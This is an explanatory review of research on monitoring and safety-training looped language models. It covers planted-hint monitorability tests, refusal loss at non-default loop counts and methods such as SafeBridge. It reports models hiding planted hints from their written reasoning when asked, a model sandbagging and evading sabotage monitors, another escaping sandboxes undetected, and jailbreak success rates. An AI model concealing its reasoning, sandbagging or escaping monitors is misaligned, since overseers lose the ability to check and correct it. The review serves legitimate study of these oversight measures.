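Opaque serial depth limits how much reasoning a model could keep out of its text, but researchers have to test directly how much it actually leaves out. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers usually have a second AI model, the monitor, do this checking. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitor typically reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text in which the agent plans them.

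### Planting a cause and looking for it in the text

Testers can rarely know for certain why a model gave a particular answer, so they supply a reason themselves. They ask a question several times without a hint and several times with one, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model succeeds much more often with the hint, the hint must explain many of those successes. A monitor then reads the chain of thought behind each success and judges whether the model openly relied on the hint.

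Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, applied this method to looped models. They calculate a score for each question, using a formula from an earlier set of tests called MonitorBench:

TE = P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)

R = TE / P(Y = 1 | X = 1)

score = min( P(Z = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1) / R, 1 )

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". X is 1 if the question includes the hint, Y is 1 if the model succeeds, and Z is 1 if the monitor reports that the model relied on the hint. TE, the total effect, is the increase in the success rate due to the hint. R is the minimum share of the successes due to the hint.

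Suppose a model solves a question in one of four attempts without the hint and in all four with it. TE is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and R is also 0.75, so at least three of the four successes depend on the hint. If the monitor flags two of the four, the score is 0.5/0.75, or 67%. If it flags three, the score is 100%, and a fourth flag can't raise it. Dividing by R avoids penalising a model for not mentioning a hint it didn't need.

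The score is lenient on questions that the model can mostly solve alone. If the model succeeds on three of four attempts without the hint and all four with it, R is only 0.25, and a single flag is enough for full marks. Using few attempts also makes the score noisy. Wang and colleagues exclude questions on which the hint did not help, but a useless hint can seem to help by chance. On a question that a model solves half the time either way, four attempts with the hint will beat four without it 36% of the time. The score then falls if the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, even though the hint had no effect. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a filter that makes scores of this type less sensitive to such questions.

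OpenAI developed a suite with three kinds of test. The first uses planted hints, the second checks whether a monitor can tell how a model reached its result, and the third checks whether the monitor can tell if the result has some property of interest, such as a deliberate flaw. OpenAI found that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and that reading the chain of thought was far more effective than reading only actions and final outputs.

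### Ouro at four, six and eight loops

Wang and colleagues ran the two Thinking versions of Ouro with their usual four loops, and with six and eight. Each of the eight tasks includes a hint. In five tasks, the hint is the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three (knowledge, preference and law), it is an extra condition the model should take into account. Each task also has two stress tests, in which the researchers ask the model to keep the hint out of its reasoning. In one of these, they also tell the model that a monitor will check the text.

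The table gives average scores in percent under the plain request for concealment, when the monitor reads only the chain of thought. All scores for a model on a task come from the same questions.

| Task | 1.4B: 4 loops | 6 | 8 | 2.6B: 4 loops | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 57.9 |
| Science | 40.8 | 33.3 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 47.6 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 43.1 |
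| Health | 39.4 | 54.7 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
| Safety | 10.0 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.7 |
| Law | 93.2 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 90.3 |
| Knowledge | 92.2 | 93.2 | 89.1 | 93.9 | 95.9 | 92.0 |
| Preference | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 97.2 |

The smaller model's scores on logic, science and engineering fall steadily as the number of loops increases. The larger model's scores on these tasks are slightly higher at six loops than at four, and fall only at eight. Scores on most of the other five tasks are relatively stable, but the smaller model's score on health questions rises by 20 points, although Wang and colleagues describe all five as relatively stable. Averaged over all eight tasks, each model's score falls by five or six points between four loops and eight.

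On science tasks, scores also fell when the researchers included the hint without asking for concealment. The smaller model's score fell from 50% at four loops to 33% at eight, and the larger model's from 66% to 50%. The averages over all tasks barely changed in this condition.

Success rates stayed about level, and changes in them did not correlate significantly with changes in the monitorability score. The length of the chains of thought did not explain the score either, and the smaller model wrote slightly more on average at eight loops than at four. Success rate and length could each have affected the score, because a model that fails more often or writes less might naturally say less about the hint.

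Another innocent explanation, that the model solved more questions by itself at eight loops and so had less reason to mention the hint, is unlikely to account for the largest fall in mentions. Without the hint, the smaller model solved 8.5% of the logic questions at four loops and 13% at eight. With the hint and the request for concealment, it solved 54% and 49%. By the formula for R, the hint accounts for at least 84% of its successes at four loops and at least 73% at eight, so the model still depended heavily on the hint even though it mentioned it much less.

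At four loops, the chain of thought for one logic puzzle contained 22 passages about the user's guess, in which the model treated the guess as its target. At six loops, there were six such passages, and the model presented the guess as a check on its own reasoning. At eight loops, the chain of thought didn't mention the guess, though the model gave the same answer.

On the logic task, letting the monitor also read the final answer raised its score for the smaller model at eight loops from 42% to 60%, recovering about half of the loss. But final answers alone were a poor substitute for the chain of thought. In the ordinary version of the law task, the score based only on the smaller model's final answers fell from 93% to 32% as the loop count rose, while the score based on its reasoning stayed above 99%.

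These results cover only the trained loop count and higher ones. At two loops, Ouro repeated itself too often on the harder tasks to be worth testing. Extra loops may have disrupted the model's writing habits without giving it any useful hidden reasoning, and a model trained with eight loops might behave differently. The logic task is also the smallest, with at most 50 questions. Wang and colleagues also tested Huginn, but it rarely used the hints and did not reliably follow the stress-test instructions.

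A model can easily use the hints without mentioning them, because it can copy a given answer without working anything out. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues gave Gemini models hints that took real computation to use. The models followed these hints less often than simple ones, and reasoned about them openly when they did. A fall in the Ouro scores is therefore weak evidence about whether a looped model could conceal a many-step plan.

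### Looped models next to ordinary ones

Wang and colleagues also compared a looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar parameter count, number of stored layers or effective depth. The table gives the average percentage scores over the eight tasks.

| Model | Similar in | Effective depth | Hint only | With request for concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (looped) | – | 44 | 81.4 | 78.8 |
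| Qwen3.5-4B | Parameters | 32 | 70.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Parameters | 42 | 72.5 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Stored layers | 24 | 66.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Stored layers | 24 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Effective depth | 40 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Effective depth | 47 | 76.9 | 75.4 |

The looped model scores highest when models are not asked to conceal the hint and second highest when they are. Several ordinary models score higher with this request than without it, probably because small models tend to discuss the request in their reasoning and so reveal the hint.

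This is compatible with the Ouro results. Nanbeige runs its layers twice, as it did in training, and is about as deep as an ordinary model. At eight loops, the smaller Ouro model has an effective depth of 192 layers and the larger one has 384, twice their depth in training. Moderate looping may therefore leave monitorability intact, even if a large increase reduces it on some tasks.

The comparison between models could also miss a real effect of looping, because the models differ in training data, fine-tuning and ability, and these differences affect scores a great deal. On logic with a request for concealment, Qwen3.5-4B scores 70% and Gemma-4-E4B 40%, although they are similar in size and neither is looped. If looping lowered Nanbeige's score by ten points, a table like this one would not show it.

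Kuhn, evhu and Westover did report a deficit in a September 2026 post, *Deep recurrent models are less robustly CoT-monitorable than normal CoT models in a setting*, which Wang and colleagues cite. They studied looping through post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. Their work is therefore relevant to what happens when a model has learned to use its extra depth, which the Ouro experiment leaves open. But the finding is about how robust monitoring is in one setting, and it doesn't establish that every looped model is harder to monitor in ordinary use.

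### GPT-6 Astra under ordinary and adversarial conditions

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the evidence comes from tests that did nothing to encourage the model to hide its reasoning. When Astra misbehaved in these tests, its chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Astra also tends to write shorter chains of thought, which OpenAI's earlier tests had found harder to monitor.

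In the adversarial tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation (sandbagging) without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Because Astra was following instructions, these results do not show how often it would try this on its own.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Researchers call this controllability and measure it by asking a model to follow a rule as it reasons, such as leaving out a topic. According to Astra's system card, the model followed such rules in 61% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to do this.

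OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside text about something else. When testers gave it a secret mathematics task that required written working, a monitor designed to find such tasks always detected it. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is less reassuring the more Astra can do without writing anything down.

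AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes without written working, while no earlier model tested had got beyond about six. According to the system card, AISI had warned that an earlier estimate for Astra might be too high because Astra's training data could have included similar problems. Even if the 40-minute figure is right, it does not show that Astra can do 40 minutes' worth of sabotage planning without writing anything down, since planning may require different skills from solving mathematics problems. A harmful task that needs some written reasoning may still be hard to detect, since a model may write down only the harmless part.

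### Fewer flags and weaker monitoring

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor catches.

Suppose an older model misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor flags 90 of them. If the monitor flags only 45 tasks for a newer model, the newer model may still misbehave in 100 tasks, with the monitor missing more of them. Or it may misbehave in only 50, with the monitor still catching 90%. The model's behaviour has improved only in the second case.

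Some evidence suggests that Astra's improvement is at least partly real. OpenAI's everyday monitors read actions as well as reasoning, and in most tests these were much harder for Astra to evade than monitors that read only its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that Astra takes fewer destructive actions in simulated workplaces, which testers can check without reading its reasoning. But the drop in flags would be more convincing if OpenAI had planted known cases of misbehaviour among the coding tasks and reported how many the monitor caught for each model.

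A monitor that reads only a model's actions can also miss misbehavior. AISI tested such a monitor on models in simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

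*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the report in which AISI published these tests, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The trend extends beyond Astra, so looping in one model can't fully explain it.

### Architecture and other possible causes

When Astra came out, Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on monitorability and was then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence. He did not think it came from the architecture or from training that directly rewarded certain chains of thought. On 10 November 2026, Pachocki, Korbak and other OpenAI researchers published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which examined the possible causes separately.

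The researchers measured two abilities that could undermine monitorability, rather than monitorability itself. These were solving problems without a chain of thought and controlling what the written reasoning says, known as controllability. They call both imperfect proxies, because a model that can solve problems without a chain of thought may still write one, and a model that can control its written reasoning may never do so unless asked.

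Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, affects how well a model can reason without writing. Models that predict text better, measured as lower perplexity, can solve more problems this way, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the correlation is strong. If lower perplexity is itself the cause, ordinary progress makes models harder to monitor even without a change in architecture, because developers aim for better text prediction in pretraining.

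Some changes in architecture also improve silent reasoning, which makes it harder to rule out a contribution from looping in Astra but does not show how large that contribution is. The effects of architecture and pretraining are hard to separate because a looped model predicts text better than an ordinary one with the same number of parameters. Looping may therefore improve silent reasoning partly by lowering perplexity. To isolate the rest of its effect, researchers would need to compare looped and ordinary models with equal perplexity and the same later training.

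Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability, although OpenAI's March study found that controllability fell with further reinforcement learning. The type of training data may explain some of the difference. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that monitorability can improve early in reinforcement learning, but that this depends strongly on the data, including how varied they are and whether they contain examples of following instructions.

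Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Avoiding looping would remove one possible cause, but developers would still have to deal with the effects of better pretraining and of data from other models.

Additional training may counteract some of this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for writing chains of thought that make its output easier to predict. They use no monitor in this training, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one after training to write shorter chains of thought, one after training against a monitor, and one after fine-tuning on artificial documents. In models without such damage, it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses. But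 text that predicts an answer well can still omit the reason for it, so testers would need to repeat the planted-hint tests after such training, at every loop count that users can select.

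## Whether safety training holds at every loop count

The loop count affected how openly Ouro wrote about planted hints, and it also affects whether Ouro refuses harmful requests. Developers usually run a model at its default loop count while training it to refuse. Running the same parameters later with fewer or more loops may produce different behaviour.

### Why the same parameters can behave differently

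The output head reads the internal state after the last loop. Training at four loops adjusts the parameters until the head produces a refusal from the fourth state, without testing what it would produce from the second or sixth.

Suppose the head refuses whenever one number in the state exceeds 1, and each loop multiplies that number by 1.5. A harmful request starts at 0.3 and a harmless one at 0.1. After four loops the numbers are 1.52 and 0.51, so the model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one, and there is nothing for training to correct. After two loops they are 0.68 and 0.23, and the model answers both. After six loops they are 3.42 and 1.14, and the model refuses both.

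Real models show something similar at low loop counts. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the internal state of the smaller Ouro Thinking model (*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, 2026). On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. The state therefore contains most of the information needed to tell the requests apart after one loop, but the model refuses far fewer of the harmful ones when it runs only that loop.

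### The results in the Ouro paper

Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro with one to eight loops on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5. Both sizes of the model became safer as the loop count rose. They kept improving from five to eight loops, even though the model was trained with only four and its scores on ordinary tests fell over that range. At four loops, the Thinking versions had harmfulness rates of 0.9% and 0.3%, or about three and one of the 330 responses.

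To look for a reason, Zhu and colleagues compared the internal states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions that all began with "How to". In the smaller base model, the two groups of states moved further apart with more loops. Most unsafe responses were to questions whose states lay near the boundary between the groups.

HEx-PHI contains only harmful requests, so a falling rate could also mean that the model refuses more of everything, as the invented model does at six loops. The experiment also provides little evidence about dedicated safety training, because Zhu and colleagues sort their 8.3 million fine-tuning examples into mathematics, code, science and chat, with no safety category.

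### A different pattern in later tests

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tested the base versions of Ouro with one to four loops. (A different team tested Ouro's monitorability.) They used four public sets of harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. They sent each request in its plain form and in adversarial versions written to get round refusals. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful, and the table gives the average percentage that were.

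| Model and requests | 1 loop | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, plain | 25.9 | 39.3 | 26.9 | 24.4 |
| 1.4B, adversarial | 29.9 | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| 2.6B, plain | 41.1 | 21.7 | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| 2.6B, adversarial | 48.1 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 71.5 |

On plain requests, both models are safer with four loops than with one, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues. But safety does not improve steadily with each added loop, since the smaller model is least safe at two loops and the larger model is safest at two. On adversarial requests, both models are much less safe with three or four loops than with one.

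The type of request explains most of the disagreement, since HEx-PHI tests only plain requests. The studies also differ in scoring and response length. Zhu and colleagues counted only responses with the highest harm score and stopped the base models after 128 tokens, while Wang and colleagues used a yes-or-no classifier and allowed 512. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. On plain requests, Azizi and colleagues report a rate of 7.9% for the smaller base model with four loops, about a third of the figure in the table.

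More loops may also make a model better at following complicated instructions, including those in an adversarial request. Azizi and colleagues found that only 59% of the smaller base model's answers to harmful requests were coherent with one loop, so some of its apparent safety at that setting may come from incompetence. This does not explain the results for every model. In their tests of the larger Thinking model, adversarial requests succeeded more often with one loop than with four.

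### Fewer loops than the default

An operator might reduce the loop count simply to save time and money. Azizi and colleagues studied this case with 260 plain harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. They discarded incoherent answers before calculating the safety figures, and measured ability on 120 GSM8K mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Measure | 1 loop | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
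| 1.4B | Harmful help | 27.0 | 23.6 | 11.7 | 7.9 |
| | Mathematics | 43.3 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 78.3 |
| 1.4B Thinking | Harmful help | 62.2 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| | Mathematics | 30.8 | 69.2 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| 2.6B Thinking | Harmful help | 34.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| | Mathematics | 51.7 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 80.0 |

At two loops, the smaller Thinking model keeps 89% of its mathematics accuracy but helps with harmful requests about five times as often. An operator who checked only the mathematics score might accept this setting. The larger Thinking model loses little safety at two loops and much more at one.

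Azizi and colleagues conclude that refusals disappear faster than general ability, but the evidence is mixed. When they compared how much of each remained at one loop, the difference was statistically clear in only one of the three models. The evidence that harmful help rises does not depend on this comparison.

### SafeBridge

Wang and colleagues first tried standard safety training. They fine-tuned Ouro on examples of safe behaviour and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Both steps trained only the output at four loops. Averaging the DPO error over all four loop counts did not improve on ordinary DPO.

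Their own method, SafeBridge, starts from the same fine-tuned model and changes both the network and the training objective. The network change adds a small, separate set of parameters for each of loops two, three and four. These parameters rescale and shift the output of each layer, so training can adjust one loop with less effect on the others. They make up about 0.02% of the model's parameters.

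The second change is a gated path, or bridge, from the state after loop two, where the fine-tuned models had produced fewer harmful responses. For a later loop d, the new state is

h_d = Norm(z_d + tanh(v_d) ⊙ h_2)

Here z_d is the output of the loop's last layer, h_2 is the state after loop two, and Norm rescales the result. The gate tanh(v_d) is a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that determines how much of each component of h_2 to add or subtract. The gate starts at zero, so the path has no effect until training changes the gate. The path carries h_2 to loops three and four in the smaller model and only to loop three in the larger one.

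The training objective uses safety labels as well as preferences. Both responses are unsafe in 44% of the 73,907 training pairs, and a preference between them does not teach the model to avoid both. SafeBridge therefore gives every response y to a request x a score at each supervised loop:

q_d = η · β · [log π_d(y|x) − log π_ref,d(y|x)]

π_d is the probability of the response at loop d, and π_ref,d is its probability in a frozen copy of the model from before this training. η is +1 for a safe response and −1 for an unsafe one, and β is 0.1. The score rises when a safe response becomes more likely or an unsafe one less likely, and the objective penalises low scores. Half of the main error is an average over loops two to four, and the other half gives extra weight to whichever loop is doing worst.

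A final term penalises a fall in this score from one loop to the next:

φ = τ · ln(1 + exp((q_d − q_{d+1})/τ)), with τ = 0.1

If a safe response scores 1.5 at loop three and 0.7 at loop four, the penalty is 0.8. If it scores 2.3 at loop four instead, the penalty is almost zero. The term thus discourages later loops from becoming less safe but allows them to become safer.

The next table shows the results for the smaller model. The last three rows give the percentage of 250 harmless XSTest requests that the model refused. These requests resemble harmful ones, so the figures are higher than they would be in ordinary conversation.

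| Measure | Version | 1 loop | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | DPO | 33.9 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 26.5 |
| | SafeBridge | 15.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Harmful, adversarial | DPO | 19.2 | 2.7 | 26.9 | 35.4 |
| | SafeBridge | 12.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Harmless, refused | Released model | 14.4 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| | DPO | 3.6 | 63.2 | 21.2 | 1.6 |
| | SafeBridge | 5.6 | 51.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

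SafeBridge greatly reduces harmful responses at the three loop counts it supervises. The larger model also improves, responding harmfully to 8–9% of adversarial requests at those loop counts. With one loop, which SafeBridge does not supervise, both models still respond harmfully to 12–17% of requests. On JailbreakBench, the smaller model responded harmfully to an average of 4.4% of requests across all adversarial conditions, but to 24% under the worst combination of conditions.

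Wang and colleagues say that SafeBridge models refuse harmless requests at a moderate rate, comparable to that of other safety-trained models. But at two loops, the smaller SafeBridge model refuses about half of the XSTest requests, nearly seven times the released model's rate. The state that feeds the bridge is thus safer partly because the model refuses too much at two loops.

Some of the gain at four loops may come from a habit the comparison models learned in the initial fine-tuning, which teaches a model to sketch its intended answer, check the sketch against a policy and then reply. In one published example, a DPO model sketched a harmful answer, recognised the problem and refused, but the classifier still counted the response as harmful. This habit may help explain why fine-tuning raised the larger model's rate of responses classified as harmful from 28% to 69% on plain requests at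 four loops.

Wang and colleagues measured ordinary ability only at four loops, where it did not decline. The smaller model's score rose from 78.2% to 80.8% on GSM8K, from 67.3% to 68.5% on MMLU and from 68.9% to 79.9% on the programming test HumanEval. Most of these gains were already present after the initial fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues removed one part of SafeBridge at a time and found that the safety labels and the separate parameters for each loop mattered most. The average rate rose from 4.4% to 20.8% without the safety labels and to 15.4% without the separate parameters. It rose to 7.7% without the bridge and to only 5.2% without the penalty for falling scores.

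### Training at random loop counts

Azizi and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They fine-tuned the smaller base model on examples of refusals, calculating the error at one randomly chosen loop for each example. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same data but calculated the error only at loop four. Both copies helped with at most 1.5% of harmful requests at every loop count. But at one loop, the copy trained only at loop four refused 87% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the copy trained at random loops and 40% for the released model.

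The advantage held across training runs with three random seeds. After training, accuracy on GSM8K was unchanged at four loops (78.3%) but fell from 43% to 30% at one loop, so a single loop is a poor setting for the model even with this remedy.

The benefit was clearer in Huginn. After safety training at the last loop only, Huginn helped with 3% of harmful requests at 32 loops and 19% at four. After safety training with random loop counts, the rate stayed at or below 4% at every loop count tested from one to 32. Developers who plan to offer several loop counts should include them all in safety training.

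It is unclear why random loop counts helped here when averaging DPO over all loops did not. The reason may be that the refusal examples show the model directly what to do, while DPO only ranks two responses. The large effect of safety labels in SafeBridge fits this explanation.

### Testing every setting that can occur

Whoever runs Ouro can change its loop count, as with Huginn. ByteDance's model card *Ouro 2.6B* lists one setting for the number of loops and another for the early-exit threshold. A safety test run only at the default settings does not cover the others. Testers need to include every loop count that a user or operator can select, down to a single loop.

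A learned stopping rule, such as Ouro's exit gate, sets the number of loops automatically. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) analyses a common design in which the model stops once the running total of the gate's stopping probabilities reaches a threshold. If the probabilities for four loops are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.9 gives four loops, 0.5 gives three and 0.3 gives two. An operator who changes the threshold can therefore change which state the head reads.

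Companies have a commercial reason to run fewer loops. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, found that Ouro's gate signals a stop three to four loops after the model has settled on a token. Most of those later loops look wasteful if the only measure is whether the token changes.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the threshold could also control how strict the model is about safety. This would work only if safety changed in one direction as the loop count increased, which it did not do in Wang and colleagues' tests. The rule also does not reserve extra computation for dangerous requests. Azizi and colleagues report that, at the earliest-stopping setting, the smaller Thinking model used an average of 2.44 loops on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones.

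Even rare early stops can raise the overall rate of harmful help. The smaller Thinking model's rate is 62.2% at one loop and 3.8% at four. If a rule sent 10% of requests to one loop and the rest to four, regardless of content, the overall rate would be 0.1 × 62.2 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 9.6%, about two and a half times the rate at four loops.

Ordinary transformers that skip layers to save computation have a related problem. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested two such systems built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in which a learned router chooses the layers for each token. On one set of harmful requests, the full model gave unsafe responses to 8% and the two systems to 42% and 31%. Restoring a single skipped layer made responses safer or less safe, depending on the layer. When Li and Harris trained a router with feedback on the safety of whole responses, the unsafe response rate was 30%, below both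 systems' rates but still far above the full model's.

Tests of stopping rules could start with the forced-exit method of Popescu and colleagues, who switch off the rule and measure the model separately at every loop. This would show a safety tester at which loop counts refusals are weak. The tester should then switch the rule back on and repeat the test at several thresholds, because the model may stop at different loops for different tokens, and a response that mixes loop counts may not behave like one written at a fixed count.

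At each setting, the test should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, both plain and adversarial. It should also record how many answers are coherent. Otherwise a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense would look safe.

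## Reading the internal states of a looped model

Refusal tests and monitors of written reasoning assess a model's output. Someone with access to the model can also record its internal state after every loop and try to interpret it. This becomes more important as models do more of their reasoning between written tokens. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards tools that inspect activations directly. Looping makes some parts of interpreting internal states easier and others harder.

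### One block, many loops

A looped model has fewer distinct parts to explain than an ordinary transformer. Huginn has only eight different layers, however many loops it runs. A looped model's states are also easier to read at the end of a loop. In an ordinary transformer, the output head is trained to decode only the last layer's state, so applying it to a middle layer is an approximation. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that every loop in a looped model ends at the same place in the network, and the normal output path can turn the state at the end of each loop into a prediction.

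A drawback of looping is that a component's location no longer shows when it acts. If layer 12 of an ordinary transformer retrieves a fact, researchers know roughly when in the computation that happens. In a looped model, the same layer runs at loop 1 and at loop 30, and may do useful work at only one of them. Changing the layer's parameters affects every loop, so researchers have to change the state at a particular loop to test a single step.

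Tools developed for ordinary models may also stop working on looped models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one such tool, the Jacobian lens, as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It uses measurements of how small changes in a state affect later states, averaged over many positions in a text. According to Olszowiec and colleagues, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found that such a lens breaks down at the boundaries between Ouro's loops and works across only about two loops in Huginn.

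### Looking for hidden steps in Huginn

The simplest reading tool is the logit lens. It takes the state s after any layer, rescales it, and multiplies it by the matrix W that the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary:

logit lens: z = norm(s) · W

coda lens: z = norm(C(norm(s))) · W

The coda lens first passes the state through C, the model's closing layers. Both lenses produce a ranking of possible next tokens, as if the model had to answer at that point.

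*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* used the two lenses to look for hidden reasoning in Huginn. The model had to answer arithmetic questions with three one-digit numbers, such as 2 × 3 + 1, without writing any steps. If a model reasons step by step internally, it should rank the intermediate result, 6, highly in an early loop and the final result, 7, highly in a later one.

The readings depended heavily on the choice of lens. After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced words such as "clarification". A researcher using only one lens could have concluded that half of these states had nothing to do with arithmetic.

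The study therefore used each lens only after the layer where it gave sensible results. It followed 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. Both digits rose quickly in the ranking during the early loops, without the expected delay between them, and the final result generally ranked above the intermediate one. In most examples the two swapped places at around loop 6. This could mean that the model revises its answer based on the intermediate result, but the study did not test this.

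This is weak evidence against hidden reasoning in general, partly because Huginn may have done little of it. The model could barely do the task, solving only 19% of the full set of 2,000 questions. On GSM8K without written working, its accuracy rose only from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and was 4.6% with 256. The lenses could also have missed hidden reasoning if the four-layer block completed both steps within one loop, or stored the intermediate result in a form that neither lens can translate.

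### When eight models choose a token

Olszowiec and colleagues compared eight looped models in October 2026. The models were Huginn, four versions of Ouro, LoopUS (a converted Qwen model), Rec-OLMo (a looped version of OLMo 2) and Parcae. For each token, they recorded the loop after which the model's leading candidate never changed again. They also checked whether the state settled by comparing the lengths of its early and late moves.

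| Model | Input recall | Loops run | Tokens whose state settles (%) | Final choice at loop 1 (% of answer tokens) | Loop by which 90% are final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | No | 6 | 10–19 | 80 | 2–5 |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | No | 6 | 40–62 | 76 | 2–4 |
| Ouro 2.6B | No | 6 | 93–96 | 89 | 1–2 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | No | 6 | 86–92 | 85 | 2–3 |
| LoopUS | No | 20 | 100 | 33 | 2 |
| Parcae | Yes | 8 | 100 | 88 | 2–3 |
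| Rec-OLMo | Yes | 16 | 100 | 88 | 1–2 |
| Huginn | Yes | 16 | 98–99 | 33 | 8–11 |

Six of the models reach their final prediction at the first loop for 76–89% of answer tokens. LoopUS needs a second loop, and only Huginn reaches its final prediction gradually.

The later loops may still matter, because most words in a worked solution are easy to predict but a few are crucial. On mathematics problems, the smaller Ouro Thinking model's leading candidate is settled at the first loop for 83% of tokens. It still changes in later loops for the rest, which is about 170 tokens in a 1,000-token answer, and a single wrong number among them can ruin the solution. When Zhu and colleagues ran this model with only one loop per token, it solved almost none of the competition problems in their tests. Olszowiec and colleagues always ran every loop, so even their first-loop readings came from text that the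 full model had written.

Looking only at the leading candidate also misses much of what the loops do. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73–88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the model had reached its final choice, and mostly made the model more certain of that choice.

The researchers tested whether later loops improve predictions by measuring how well each loop predicted the next token of the prompt, where the correct answer is known. Huginn's accuracy on mathematics prompts rose from 45% to 62%, with nearly all of the gain in the first ten loops. The smaller base Ouro model did best at its third or fourth loop, and the two loops beyond its training range lowered its accuracy from 60.5% to 58.0%. The Thinking versions of Ouro usually did best at loop 1 or 2. In the smaller Thinking model, the later loops corrected the prediction for 7.0% of tokens but turned a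 correct prediction into a wrong one for 9.1%.

This measures how well a model predicts the wording of a question, not how well it solves the question. Fine-tuning on long chains of thought may have made the later loops better at writing answers but worse at predicting questions.

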